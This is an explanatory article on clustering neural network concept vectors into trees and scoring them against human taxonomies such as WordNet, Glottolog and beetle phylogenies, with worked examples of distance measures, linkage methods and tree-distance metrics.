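# Comparing a Neural Network's Concept Tree with Human Taxonomies

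## How a network's concepts become a tree

A neural network turns the text, images or sound it processes into lists of numbers, and similar things tend to get similar lists. Researchers can take the lists for a set of concepts, measure how far apart they are, and join the nearest ones step by step until all the concepts form a single tree. People have long drawn such trees by hand. Biologists sort species into genera and families, linguists sort languages into families and subgroups, and the lexical database WordNet arranges English nouns from "entity" down to "cockatoo". Comparing a network's tree with a human one is a way to check whether the network groups things as its makers intended.

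Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues argue in *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) that a chatbot is reliable only if it considers the same things alike as its users do. Their reason is that a fact about one thing affects what people and language models predict about similar things. Someone who hears that robins have sesamoid bones will expect sparrows to have them too, but will be much less sure about whales. A model whose categories differ from that person's would extend the fact to different animals.

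### From activations to concept vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. The activations for one token in one sentence represent a concept poorly, because they also depend on the topic, the grammar and the preceding text. Researchers therefore usually average the activations over many inputs that share the concept, which produces a list of numbers called a concept vector.

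Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied this method to 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations within each story, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across all the stories for that emotion to get one vector. They subtracted the mean over all the emotions from each vector. Finally, they found the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text and removed those directions from the vectors.

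Other methods use fewer prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses one per concept, "Tell me about" followed by the word. It takes the activations at the last token and subtracts the average activations for 100 unrelated nouns. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) get their Gemma 2B vectors without prompts by reading them from the model's output layer, which stores a fixed vector for every token the model can produce.

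A tree depends on the method used to build it and the layer it comes from, as well as on the network. How much these choices matter varies. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors kept much the same pattern of similarities from the early-middle layers to the late ones. This suggests that the choice among those layers matters little for those concepts in that model, but it is weak evidence about other models or concepts.

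### Cosine and Euclidean distance

The next step replaces the vectors with a table that holds one number for each pair of concepts. For 171 emotions that makes 14,535 pairs. Each number is a dissimilarity: the larger it is, the less alike the two concepts are. Two measures dominate. For vectors x and y with p numbers each, Euclidean distance is the straight-line gap between them:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₚ − yₚ)²]

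Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

d(x, y) = 1 − (x₁y₁ + … + xₚyₚ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles, and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In Sofroniew and colleagues' data, the cosine distance between joy and sadness is more than 1.

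Cosine distance and Euclidean distance can give a concept different nearest neighbors. Suppose a toy network gives robin the vector (2, 1), sparrow (6, 3) and trout (1, 2). Robin and sparrow point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, while robin and trout are 0.2 apart. By Euclidean distance, robin is 4.47 from sparrow and only 1.41 from trout. A tree built from cosine distance would therefore pair robin with sparrow, while one built from Euclidean distance would pair robin with trout.

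Euclidean and cosine distance disagree because concept vectors differ in length. If every vector had length 1, squared Euclidean distance would be exactly twice cosine distance, and both measures would rank all pairs in the same order. The vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, from Gemma 3 27B, have 5,376 numbers each and an average length of 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982, about a fifth of the average. Subtracting the same mean vector from every concept leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged but can change every cosine distance.

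The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance sometimes makes little difference. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the two gave almost identical results on tests of word meaning. That result covers only one set of vectors, so anyone using a different set has to repeat the check.

Strictly speaking, cosine distance is not a distance. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, reserve that word for measures that obey the triangle inequality, under which a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For three vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance between the outer two is 1, but the detour through the middle one adds up to only 0.59. Clustering algorithms can still run on a table of cosine distances.

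### From the table to a tree

Most algorithms in use are agglomerative. Each concept starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The linkage is the rule for measuring how close two groups are once they contain more than one member.

Average linkage defines the distance between two groups as the mean dissimilarity over all pairs with one member in each group. Biologists call it UPGMA (unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean). The following table gives made-up dissimilarities between five animals, few enough to work through by hand.

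| | cat | horse | sparrow | eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| **cat** | | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| **horse** | | | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| **sparrow** | | | | 0.30 |

The smallest entry is 0.20, between dog and cat, so they merge first. The new group's dissimilarity to horse is the average of 0.32 and 0.40, which is 0.36. Its dissimilarity is 0.66 to sparrow and 0.68 to eagle. The smallest remaining entry is 0.30, between sparrow and eagle, so they merge next. Horse then joins dog and cat at a height of 0.36. The six pairs of one mammal and one bird have an average dissimilarity of 0.70, so the last two groups merge at that height.

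Ward linkage, which Joe Ward published in 1963, works from the spread of the vectors inside each group. At every step it merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total spread. For groups of a and b members, with mean vectors m and m′, the cost of a merger is

ab / (a + b) × ‖m − m′‖²

Merging two groups of ten therefore adds ten times as much to the quantity Ward's method minimizes as merging two single concepts the same distance apart, so the method tends to produce groups of similar size. The formula assumes Euclidean distances. Ward's method will run on other dissimilarities, but *Unsupervised learning of dynamical and molecular similarity using variance minimization* (2017) notes that the quantity it minimizes is then no longer a variance in the Euclidean sense. Murtagh and Legendre found that two standard functions for "Ward" clustering in the statistics language R gave different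 outputs for the same table, because one needed squared distances as input and the other did not. The wrong kind of input can change the tree's branching as well as its heights.

Neighbor joining comes from evolutionary biology. It takes a table of dissimilarities and returns a tree with a length on every branch, as *Combinatorial and computational investigations of Neighbor-Joining bias* (2020) sets out. The algorithm begins with a star, in which every item hangs from one central point, and pulls out one pair at a time. It does not simply pick the closest pair. It also allows for how far each item lies from everything else, by choosing the pair with the lowest value of

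(n − 2) × d(i, j) − (sum of row i) − (sum of row j)

where n is the number of items still to join, and a row's sum adds up one item's dissimilarities to all the others. For the five animals this comes to −3.20 for dog and cat and −3.90 for sparrow and eagle, so the birds pair up first although dog and cat are closer. Dog and cat still end up together. But the branch that separates them from the rest is only 0.035 long, against 0.385 for the branch that sets the birds apart. On these numbers the pairing of dog with cat, leaving the horse out, rests on very little.

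Studies differ in the algorithm and distance measure they use to build the tree. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies average linkage and Euclidean distance to a model that controls robots. Sobotka and colleagues use cosine distance and a different merging algorithm. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) uses neighbor joining to build a tree of the world's languages from a translation model.

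### Reading the tree

The five animals are the leaves of the tree, the items at its tips. Average linkage produces a rooted tree, whose root is the last merger, at the top. In a rooted tree, all the leaves below one branching point form a clade. Leaving aside single leaves and the whole set, the animal tree has three clades: dog and cat; dog, cat and horse; sparrow and eagle. The height of a branching point is the dissimilarity at which its groups merged, which is 0.36 for the three mammals. Many biologists draw the branching point at half that height, so that the length of the path between two leaves equals the dissimilarity at which their groups merged.

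Neighbor joining gives an unrooted tree. Such a tree has no top, so its groups can't be defined as the leaves below a node and are defined by splits instead. Removing an internal branch splits the leaves into two sets, such as dog and cat on one side and horse, sparrow and eagle on the other. The animal tree has three clades but only two splits, because removing the branch between the birds and the mammals separates out both groups at once. Someone has to choose where to root the tree. Biologists often include a species they know to be a distant relative of the others and put the root on its branch.

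A polytomy is a branching point with more than two branches leading down from it. Davidson and Sullivant (2013), in *Distance-based phylogenetic methods around a polytomy*, give two explanations for polytomies in biologists' trees: many species may have arisen at a single event, or the data may be too thin to show which pair split off first. Average linkage and neighbor joining do not normally return polytomies, because they join two groups at a time. If dog, cat and horse were equally far apart, either method would still pair two of them and leave the third outside. A three-way branching can be broken into pairs in three ways, a four-way one in 15 and a five-way one in 105, and noise in the table can determine which one appears. Davidson and Sullivant also compared both methods with an ideal but slow procedure that searches for the tree that best fits the table overall. Their results suggest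 that the two fast methods can agree poorly with this procedure near a polytomy.

A clustering algorithm produces a tree from any input. It joins n leaves in n − 1 mergers, so a table of random numbers yields as complete a diagram as a table of real dissimilarities. Sobotka and colleagues clustered a model's vectors for eight invented names before the model had read anything about them, and the algorithm produced a full tree with the wrong groups. A tree is therefore not evidence that the network holds a taxonomy, and whether its concepts form a tree at all requires a separate test. The diagram also doesn't show which clades would reappear with a new sample of inputs. To measure that, biologists rebuild the tree many times from resampled data and count how often each clade reappears, a figure known as clade support.

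### What human taxonomies look like

The reference taxonomy is the human classification compared with the network's tree, and the intended clades are the groups in that taxonomy that should stay together. Reference taxonomies differ in shape from the trees that algorithms produce.

WordNet began at Princeton University in 1985. It groups words with the same meaning into entries and links each entry to a more general one, so that a parrot is a bird and a bird is an animal. An entry can have several parents, so *The Topology of WordNet* (2003) calls WordNet "a directed acyclic graph and not a tree". In *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, Koeva and Hristov (2023) counted 1,421 entries with more than one parent among the 82,114 for nouns, or under 2 percent. A spoon, for example, is both cutlery and a container. Some of these entries are high in the hierarchy. "Person" comes under both "organism"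 and "causal agent", so every kind of person inherits two routes to the top.

Making a tree requires cutting the extra parent links, and people can reasonably disagree about which to cut. Nava and Wyart keep the parents that place each word as deep as possible below the root. Koeva and Hristov went through the entries by hand and kept the parent that expresses a true "is a kind of" relation. For example, the potato has three parents in WordNet: starches, root vegetables and solanaceous vegetables, the group that also includes peppers and tomatoes. Koeva and Hristov kept solanaceous vegetables. Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, gave the same task to four small language models, which agreed with the manual choice for 45 to 54 percent of the entries. Nearly all of these entries have just two parents, so choosing at random would do about as well. The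 same network can therefore match one tree made from WordNet and fail to match another.

In biological classification, a species belongs to one genus and a genus to one family, so the problem of several parents doesn't arise. But a group often has many direct subdivisions. The genus *Panthera*, for example, contains the lion, tiger, leopard, jaguar and snow leopard, with no smaller groups among them. *CVTree for 16S rRNA* (2025), which builds trees of microbes from a single gene, handles this by looking for clades whose members share a taxonomic group. The clades divide the microbes more finely than the taxonomy does.

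Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, groups dialects into languages, languages into subgroups and subgroups into families. Its branching points also often have many branches. It has no single root because it keeps language families separate unless they have a demonstrated common ancestor, so a comparison that covers several families has to join them at an artificial root.

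None of the three taxonomies has branch lengths. WordNet records that a cockatoo is a kind of parrot but not how far apart they are, and two biological families can differ greatly in age. Comparing the network's tree with such a taxonomy can therefore test its groupings but not its heights. Broad branching can also make a score unfair. Suppose the reference taxonomy for the five animals has only two groups, mammals and birds. The tree from average linkage contains both groups, plus a clade pairing dog with cat, which the taxonomy neither includes nor contradicts. Counting that clade as an error would penalize the network for being more detailed than the taxonomy.

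### Two choices of distance

Scoring how well two trees match requires a tree distance, which compares finished trees over the same leaves. This differs from a dissimilarity, which compares two concepts and helps determine which tree the algorithm draws. The best-known tree distance, Robinson-Foulds, counts the clades or splits found in only one of the two trees. A poorly chosen dissimilarity can hide groups that the vectors contain. Independently, a poorly chosen tree distance can give a bad score to a tree with all the right groups.

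Biologists have worked on tree distances and clade support for decades, and their tools can be applied directly to concept trees. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (Chakerian and Holmes, 2010) notes that hierarchical clustering and evolutionary tree-building "output the same mathematical objects". Chakerian and Holmes also point out that a biologist can derive the dissimilarity measure from a model of how DNA mutates, while ordinary clustering has no evolutionary model to justify the choice. The analyst therefore has to choose the measure for concept vectors.

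Few studies have applied the full set of these tools to a network's own categories. A common shortcut is to compare similarities without building a tree from the network. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), for example, compares the pairwise similarities between a model's concepts with path-based similarities in WordNet. Much of the experience with tree distances and clade support therefore comes from biology and linguistics, where a network sometimes supplies the data. In *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction* (2026), an image model describes each insect genus with 768 numbers, and a program for evolutionary analysis treats those numbers as if they were measurements of the insects' bodies.

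## A planted taxonomy of eight invented creatures

When a network's tree differs from WordNet, the network may have failed to learn the categories, or its training text may reflect a different grouping. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by inventing a taxonomy and planting it in the training text. They then checked whether a clustering algorithm could recover it from the network's vectors.

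### The planted tree

The taxonomy covers eight entities with made-up names such as "hodger" and "ruper". At the root, they divide into two groups of four. Each group divides into two pairs, and each pair into two single entities, making seven branching points in total. Each branching point has two made-up properties, like "gruffres branely", which belong to every entity below it. The two members of a pair therefore share six properties, entities from different pairs in the same group of four share four, and entities from different groups of four share two.

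The training text never mentions the groups. Each sentence gives one creature one property, as in "It is known that hodger gruffres branely", using one of 30 phrasings. The invented words came from a program that generates pronounceable non-words, so the models had no earlier information about these creatures.

Sobotka and colleagues resumed training language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, using published copies that the developers had saved partway through pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. For the first 5,000 of 10,000 steps, four of the 32 passages in each batch contained invented facts, and the other 28 came from the model's usual text. The invented facts made up about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens.

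To build the trees, the researchers used cosine distance to cluster the activations at the last token of each name. They took these activations from layer 8 of 12 in Pythia 160M, which has 160 million adjustable weights, and layer 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion. Before the models were given the invented facts, neither tree matched the planted one. Afterwards, the tree from OLMo 2 1B matched it exactly, and the tree from Pythia 160M came close.

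### Scoring a near miss

Robinson-Foulds distance, the count of clades found in only one of two trees, puts a number on "close". If C₁ and C₂ are the sets of clades in the two trees, then

RF = |C₁| + |C₂| − 2 × |C₁ ∩ C₂|

where the last term counts the clades the trees have in common. Single leaves and the full set of leaves appear in every tree, so they never add to the distance. Böcker, Canzar and Klau (2013), in *The generalized Robinson-Foulds metric*, call these clades trivial and leave them out.

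The eight creatures, A to H, form the planted tree ((AB)(CD))((EF)(GH)). It has six non-trivial clades: AB, CD, EF, GH, ABCD and EFGH. Every rooted binary tree with eight leaves has six, so the largest possible distance between two such trees is 12, or 2(n − 2) for n leaves. *Computing the Distribution of a Tree Metric* (2008) notes that the maximum for unrooted trees is 2(n − 3), which comes to 10 for eight leaves.

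The tree from OLMo 2 1B is at distance 0 from the planted taxonomy. If a network swapped B and C, giving ((AC)(BD))((EF)(GH)), four of the six clades would survive and the distance would be 12 − 8 = 4. If it swapped B and E instead, putting each in the wrong group of four, only CD and GH would survive and the distance would be 8. A clade that is nearly right counts as wrong, so a single swap can produce two-thirds of the maximum distance.

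Published scores need careful reading because scores with the same name can use different scales. According to *Phylogenetic tree distance computation over succinct representations* (Branco, Vaz and Francisco, 2023), most software divides the count by two, and programs often normalize it as well. A distance of 4 out of 12 may therefore appear as 2 or as 0.33.

### How likely is a match by chance?

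*Isomorphism and Symmetries in Random Phylogenetic Trees* (Bóna and Flajolet, 2009) gives the number of rooted binary trees on n labeled leaves as 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3). The formula follows from adding leaves one at a time. The next leaf can attach to a tree with k leaves in 2k − 1 places, either on one of its 2k − 2 branches or above the root. For eight leaves the product is 135,135, so an algorithm that picked a tree uniformly at random would find the planted one once in 135,135 attempts on average.

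That is the wrong baseline, because the algorithm could not have returned most of those trees. Sobotka and colleagues used Matching Affinity Clustering, which Hajiaghayi and Knittel (2021) introduced in *Improved Hierarchical Clustering on Massive Datasets with Broad Guarantees*. In each round, the algorithm finds the way of pairing all the current groups that gives the smallest total average-linkage distance, then merges every pair at once. Eight entities become four pairs, then two groups of four, then one tree. Hajiaghayi and Knittel point out that the groups are always perfectly balanced when the number of items is a power of two. Sobotka and colleagues chose the algorithm because it gives trees of the same shape as their taxonomy, which ordinary agglomerative clustering usually doesn't.

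There are only 315 perfectly balanced trees on eight leaves, because the entities can be paired in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways and the resulting four pairs can be paired in 3. Sequence *A096351* in OEIS, an online catalogue of number sequences, gives the same figure for the number of different draws in an eight-team knockout tournament. The chance of an exact match is therefore 1 in 315, or 0.3 percent. That is still low, but using 135,135 would make the match look 429 times less likely than it was.

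The 1 in 315 figure holds even if some names had similar vectors from the start because of their spelling. The researchers assigned names to positions in the tree at random, so such similarities were no more likely to favor the planted tree than any of the other 314.

The 315 trees also give a baseline for near misses. Sorting them by their distance from the planted tree gives this table.

| Robinson-Foulds distance | Balanced trees | Share |
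|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 36 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 96 | 30.5% |
| 12 | 176 | 55.9% |

The smallest possible error gives a distance of 4. A random balanced tree has a distance of 4 or less once in 45 attempts, and 8 or less about once in seven. Sobotka and colleagues describe the Pythia tree as near-perfect but give it no score, and its value as evidence depends a good deal on which of these errors it contains. Counting by hand soon becomes impractical for larger taxonomies. *Computing the Distribution of a Tree Metric* gives an efficient algorithm for the distribution of distances from a fixed tree, but its counts include all binary trees and would again be the wrong baseline for a method that forces balance.

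Forced balance also limits how far the result applies to other networks. The algorithm supplied the shape of the tree, so the vectors determined only which entity went where. With real concepts, the shape is usually unknown. Given six mammals and two birds, Matching Affinity Clustering could never return the six mammals as a clade, however clearly the vectors separated them from the birds. Average linkage could, and running it on the vectors for the eight invented creatures would have been a useful extra test.

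Each published tree also comes from a single seed, or random set-up, although the researchers repeated the training three times with a new vocabulary each time. Even if they had picked the best of three, an exact match would occur by chance only about once in 105 attempts, so chance remains a poor explanation for the OLMo result. The diagrams carry no clade support, so they don't show whether the pair AB is well separated from the other entities or might have broken up with a slightly different set of sentences.

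Sobotka and colleagues partly fill this gap with another measurement, the average cosine similarity between entities over 12 sentence templates and all three seeds. It was lowest for entities from different fours, higher for entities from different pairs in the same four, and highest within a pair. The planted structure is therefore present when the runs are averaged together, but an average over many pairs can hide one clade that fails.

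### Why shared properties give nested vectors

Nothing in the training objective asks for a tree. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain how one can arise anyway, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. It takes an item x, such as a canary, and predicts its properties in two steps. A first table of weights W₁ turns the item into a hidden vector h, and a second table W₂ turns h into predicted properties:

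h = W₁x, ŷ = W₂h

Singular value decomposition breaks the full list of items and properties into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs a distinction between items with the properties that go with it, and has a strength s. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one pattern separates animals from plants and is linked to the ability to move. Weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

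If the weights start out very small, the time the network needs to learn a pattern is roughly

t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength and τ sets the overall pace. Stronger patterns come first. In hierarchical data these are the broad distinctions, because they account for more of the properties across all the items. The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, much as children learn broad categories before narrow ones.

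Each pattern also becomes a direction in the hidden vector. An item's coordinate in that direction is its position on the distinction multiplied by √s. A canary and a salmon get the same large coordinate for being animals and differ only in smaller ones, so their hidden vectors are more similar to each other than to an oak's.

The same formulas apply to the planted taxonomy. If we count only the shared properties, the strength is √28 for the pattern common to all eight entities, √12 for the division into fours, and 2 for each division of a four into pairs. The hidden vectors then have a cosine similarity of 1 within a pair, 0.37 between pairs in the same four, and 0.14 between entities in different fours. Average linkage would recover the planted tree from these similarities without forced balance.

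Language models are far more complicated than this network, so the theory did not guarantee the result in OLMo 2. The theory also depends on the starting weights. When Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from large random weights, the networks learned the same answers but ended up with different patterns of similarity.

### Does the model use the categories?

A tree describes vectors at one layer, and the model may or may not rely on that structure when it produces text. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether it does by using property induction, psychologists' term for extending a fact about one category to another, such as from robins to sparrows.

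In the simple network, induction follows directly from the hidden vectors. If the network learns a new property for item i by adjusting only the weights that lead to that property, its prediction of the same property for item j is

ŷ = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ‖²

For the planted taxonomy, this gives a full-strength prediction for the other creature in the pair, 0.37 for the other pair in the same group of four, and 0.14 for the remaining four creatures.

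Sobotka and colleagues gave one entity a probe property that appeared with no other entity in training. The other entity in its pair was the target, and each of the remaining six had its own control property. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to each property in a sentence about the target. For example, training included "bisder chubbles bragely" but no sentence about how a ruper chubbles. If the model groups bisder with ruper, it should assign a higher probability to "ruper chubbles bragely" than to "ruper chubbles rourly", where "rourly" belongs to an entity from another pair. The score, called the induction advantage, is the log-probability of the probe property minus the average log-probability of the six controls. Comparing whole phrases gave unreliable results, so the researchers supplied the verb and scored only the adverb.

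The probe property spread to its partner more strongly than the controls did in both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. Ten of the 12 test phrasings had not appeared in training, so the models had not simply memorized a sentence pattern. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text but kept the probe and control facts. This is good evidence that the shared properties caused the effect.

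Each run of the behavioral test has one probe property, so it directly tests only one pair, while the tree covers all six clades. The score also averages over controls from the target's own group of four and from the other group, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes the two groups.

### What behavior adds to a tree

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied the same kind of two-step linear network on a task that links items to positions in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. The network still gave every correct answer because the second set of weights compensated for the first. A tree built from those vectors would not match the hierarchy, even though the network had learned it.

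A network could also yield the planted tree without using it, because later layers can change what the network does while the hidden vectors stay the same. Even a high score for the tree therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. The induction test can rule out this error because it measures the network's output, and it doesn't require choosing a layer, a dissimilarity or a linkage.

Such mismatches may be uncommon in practice. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks least sensitive to random noise in their weights have hidden similarities that follow the task. They suggest that training methods that favor small weights may push networks in that direction, but they describe this as a tendency that researchers have to justify in each case.

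The prompt can also change which categories a model uses. Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on one taxonomy, then prompted them with facts from a conflicting one. As the prompt repeated those facts, the models began to extend the probe property according to the prompt's groups. A tree built from neutral sentences would have predicted the wrong generalization.

The most surprising behavioral result was that the induction advantage fell as models grew, with the amount of invented text held fixed. This happened across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize each fact separately and so have less need to compress the facts into categories. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models memorized the facts faster and showed a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps.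 However, size was not the only difference between the models, because each kept the learning rate of its original training run. Developers also usually train larger models on more data, and more exposure to the taxonomy might restore the effect.

The published trees cover only OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 160M, so it is unknown whether the larger models have a less distinct taxonomy or an equally distinct one that they use less.

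## Scoring language and insect trees against expert classifications

The taxonomy that Sobotka and colleagues planted has two branches at every branching point. Most expert classifications have polytomies, or branching points with more than two branches, so comparing one with an algorithm's binary tree requires deciding how to treat groups that the experts never subdivided. Linguists who build language trees by computer have worked on this problem for years. Researchers who build insect trees from photographs face it too, but they tend to use a different tree distance. On both distances, 0 is a perfect match. A recent tree of 974 languages scores 0.04, and a recent tree of 44 beetle genera scores 0.65. Part of that gap arises because the two distances penalize different errors and give different scores to a random tree.

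### Trees of 974 languages

*Beyond cognacy* (Jäger 2026) compared three ways of turning word lists into a language tree. After the study first came out in 2025, Jäger found three defects in the code for one of the methods and reran the whole analysis, which changed every number but not the conclusions. The figures below come from the corrected version of August 2026.

The data are words for 110 basic concepts, with at least 40 covered in each language. Each method converts the words into a table of zeros and ones with one row per language. A standard program then searches for the tree that makes the table most probable, given a model of how languages gain and lose features.

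The three methods differ in what the columns record. The first uses experts' judgments of which words are cognates, meaning words that descend from the same ancestral word, such as English "father" and German "Vater". The second uses software to group the cognates and adds columns for the sounds in each word. The third needs no expert judgments about cognates. It lines up all the words for a concept sound by sound and records which sound each language has in each position.

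Jäger compared the resulting trees, which are all binary, with Glottolog and its many polytomies.

### Why a perfect tree can get a bad score

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a reference taxonomy has nine species in three genera of three, with no further detail. As an unrooted tree it has three splits, each of which separates one genus from the other two. A binary tree with nine leaves always has six. Even if the algorithm's tree contains all three genera, it has three further splits inside them, and the Robinson-Foulds distance is

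RF = 3 + 6 − 2 × 3 = 3

The lowest score a binary tree can get here is 3, and a tree that breaks up all three genera scores 9. The usual way to normalize the distance is to divide it by 2n − 6, its maximum for two binary trees, which is 12 here. The normalized score therefore runs from 0.25 for a perfect tree to 0.75 for one that breaks up every genus, and a reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1 will misjudge both.

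Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2011), in *On the accuracy of language trees*, faced this problem when they scored computed trees against Ethnologue, another catalogue of the world's languages. They wanted to separate real contradictions from cases where the catalogue has less detail. One of their solutions, the generalized Robinson-Foulds score, counts only the splits in the computed tree that contradict the reference, so the perfect nine-species tree scores 0. Their other solution, which Jäger uses, compares sets of four leaves instead of splits.

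### Counting quartets

Any four leaves a, b, c and d of an unrooted tree form a quartet. A binary tree always separates them into two pairs, in one of three ways: ab from cd, ac from bd, or ad from bc. A polytomy can leave the quartet unresolved, with no pairing at all. The quartet distance between two trees with n leaves is

QD = (q₁ + q₂ − 2s − d) / C(n, 4)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of quartets that the first and second trees resolve, s is the number that both resolve the same way, and d is the number that both resolve differently. C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four leaves from n. For two binary trees, the formula reduces to d / C(n, 4), the share of quartets on which they disagree.

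The ordinary quartet distance still penalizes extra detail. Nine species make 126 quartets, and the three-genus reference resolves 108 of them. The other 18 consist of a whole genus plus one outside species, and the reference does not show which two members of the genus are closest. A binary tree has to resolve these 18, so even one that agrees with the reference on all 108 others has a distance of 18/126, or 0.14.

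The generalized quartet distance leaves those quartets out:

GQD = d / q_ref

where q_ref is the number of quartets that the reference resolves. The perfect nine-species tree now scores 0. The measure also has a simple chance level. A random binary tree picks one of the three pairings for each quartet with equal probability, so it gets two-thirds of them wrong on average and scores about 0.67. Scores can go higher, up to 1, but only if the tree does worse than chance.

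The chance level varies between reference classifications, so it is worth computing for each one. When Pompei and colleagues scored random trees against Ethnologue, the average was 0.64 for the language families of Eurasia, close to two-thirds, but 0.48 for those of Africa. The African average is probably lower because Ethnologue leaves some families completely unresolved, and any tree scores 0 on such a family.

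The formula also gives a perfect score to a tree with no internal branches, because such a tree resolves no quartets and d is therefore 0. Clustering algorithms normally avoid this problem because they return binary trees. But removing poorly supported branches before scoring will tend to improve the score just by making the tree less specific. To guard against this, analysts can also report s / q_ref, the share of the reference's quartets that the tree gets right.

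Rooted trees, such as those from average linkage, can be compared using only three leaves at a time, because the tree shows which two of them join first. *Algorithms for Computing the Triplet Quartet Distances for Binary General Trees* covers both the triplet and quartet distances, including for trees with polytomies.

### What the language scores measure

These are Jäger's generalized quartet distances from Glottolog. Lower is better.

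| | Expert cognates | Automatic cognates and sounds | Aligned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 974 languages | 0.194 | 0.092 | 0.036 |
| 100 random samples of 100 languages (mean) | 0.269 | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 15 language families, scored separately (mean) | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.190 |

The tree built from aligned words for all 974 languages contradicts Glottolog on fewer than 4 percent of the quartets Glottolog resolves. Their advantage almost disappears within single families. Aligned words come closest to Glottolog in seven of the 15 families, expert cognates in five and the automatic method in three. For Austronesian, the family that includes Malay and Hawaiian, the aligned-word tree scores 0.242 and the expert-cognate tree 0.104.

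The same method can score 0.036 on the world and 0.19 on an average family because the world score mostly measures whether a tree keeps families together, while the family score measures how it arranges the languages within a family. Suppose 100 languages came from ten families of ten, with the families joined at an artificial root. If a quartet has two languages from one family and either two from another or one each from two others, a tree only has to keep the families together to get it right. Such quartets make up at least 94 percent of those the reference resolves, so a tree could scramble the languages within every family and still score well on the world.

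This also helps explain why expert cognates score poorly on the global tree. Experts assign cognates only within a family, so the table contains no information about how languages from different families compare. This gap doesn't affect comparisons within a family, where the experts' judgments remain competitive.

A score for a network's concept tree has the same weakness. If the reference taxonomy has many broad categories, most of its resolved quartets test whether the network separates animals from tools and vehicles, and very few test whether it separates mammals from birds. Scoring each large category separately, as Jäger did, fixes this.

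Jäger also checked the trees against Grambank, a database of grammatical features, which was not used to build them. On the full set of languages, the trees built from aligned words again did best. Those built from expert cognates came second, although the automatic method was much closer to Glottolog. A tree can agree with an expert classification for the wrong reasons, and agreement with a second standard based on different data makes that less likely.

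### Trees of 44 beetle genera

The beetle tree comes from the June 2026 paper *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction*. The paper uses 13,887 photographs of pinned rove beetles from *Rove-Tree-11* (Hunt and Pedersen, 2022), which also includes a reference tree of the beetles' evolution. The researchers started with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and trained it to tell the 44 genera apart. In a second version, they also trained it to match each genus's images to a written description of its legs, antennae and other features. GPT-5.2 drafted the descriptions, and specialists corrected them.

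An evolutionary analysis program then built a tree from the average vector for each genus. The researchers scored the tree by normalized Robinson-Foulds distance, which is the raw distance divided by 2 × 44 − 6 = 82. The table gives the median results, with the number of splits each tree shares with the reference.

| Image model | Normalized RF | Shared splits |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without further training | 0.7195 | 8 |
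| Trained on images | 0.6951 | 9 |
| Trained on images and text | 0.6463 | 11 |

The improvement from 0.72 to 0.65 comes from three splits. It may be real, but the original DINOv2 model varied by nearly two splits from run to run. The descriptions also cover features that beetle specialists use, so the text may have biased the network toward the human classification.

The network was trained on photographs of every genus, so the scores do not show how it would arrange beetles from other genera. *The Phantom of the Elytra* (2025) uses the same collection for a harder test, in which the training and test images come from different subfamilies.

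The scale is misleading here because of polytomies. The study also tried an image model, BEiT v2, whose tree shares no splits with the reference. If both trees were binary, each would have 41 splits, all 82 would differ, and the score would be 1. The published score is 0.9146, which corresponds to 75 differing splits. All the other results in the study also imply a total of 75 splits in the two trees. The other seven are presumably missing because of polytomies in the reference, which would then have 34 splits.

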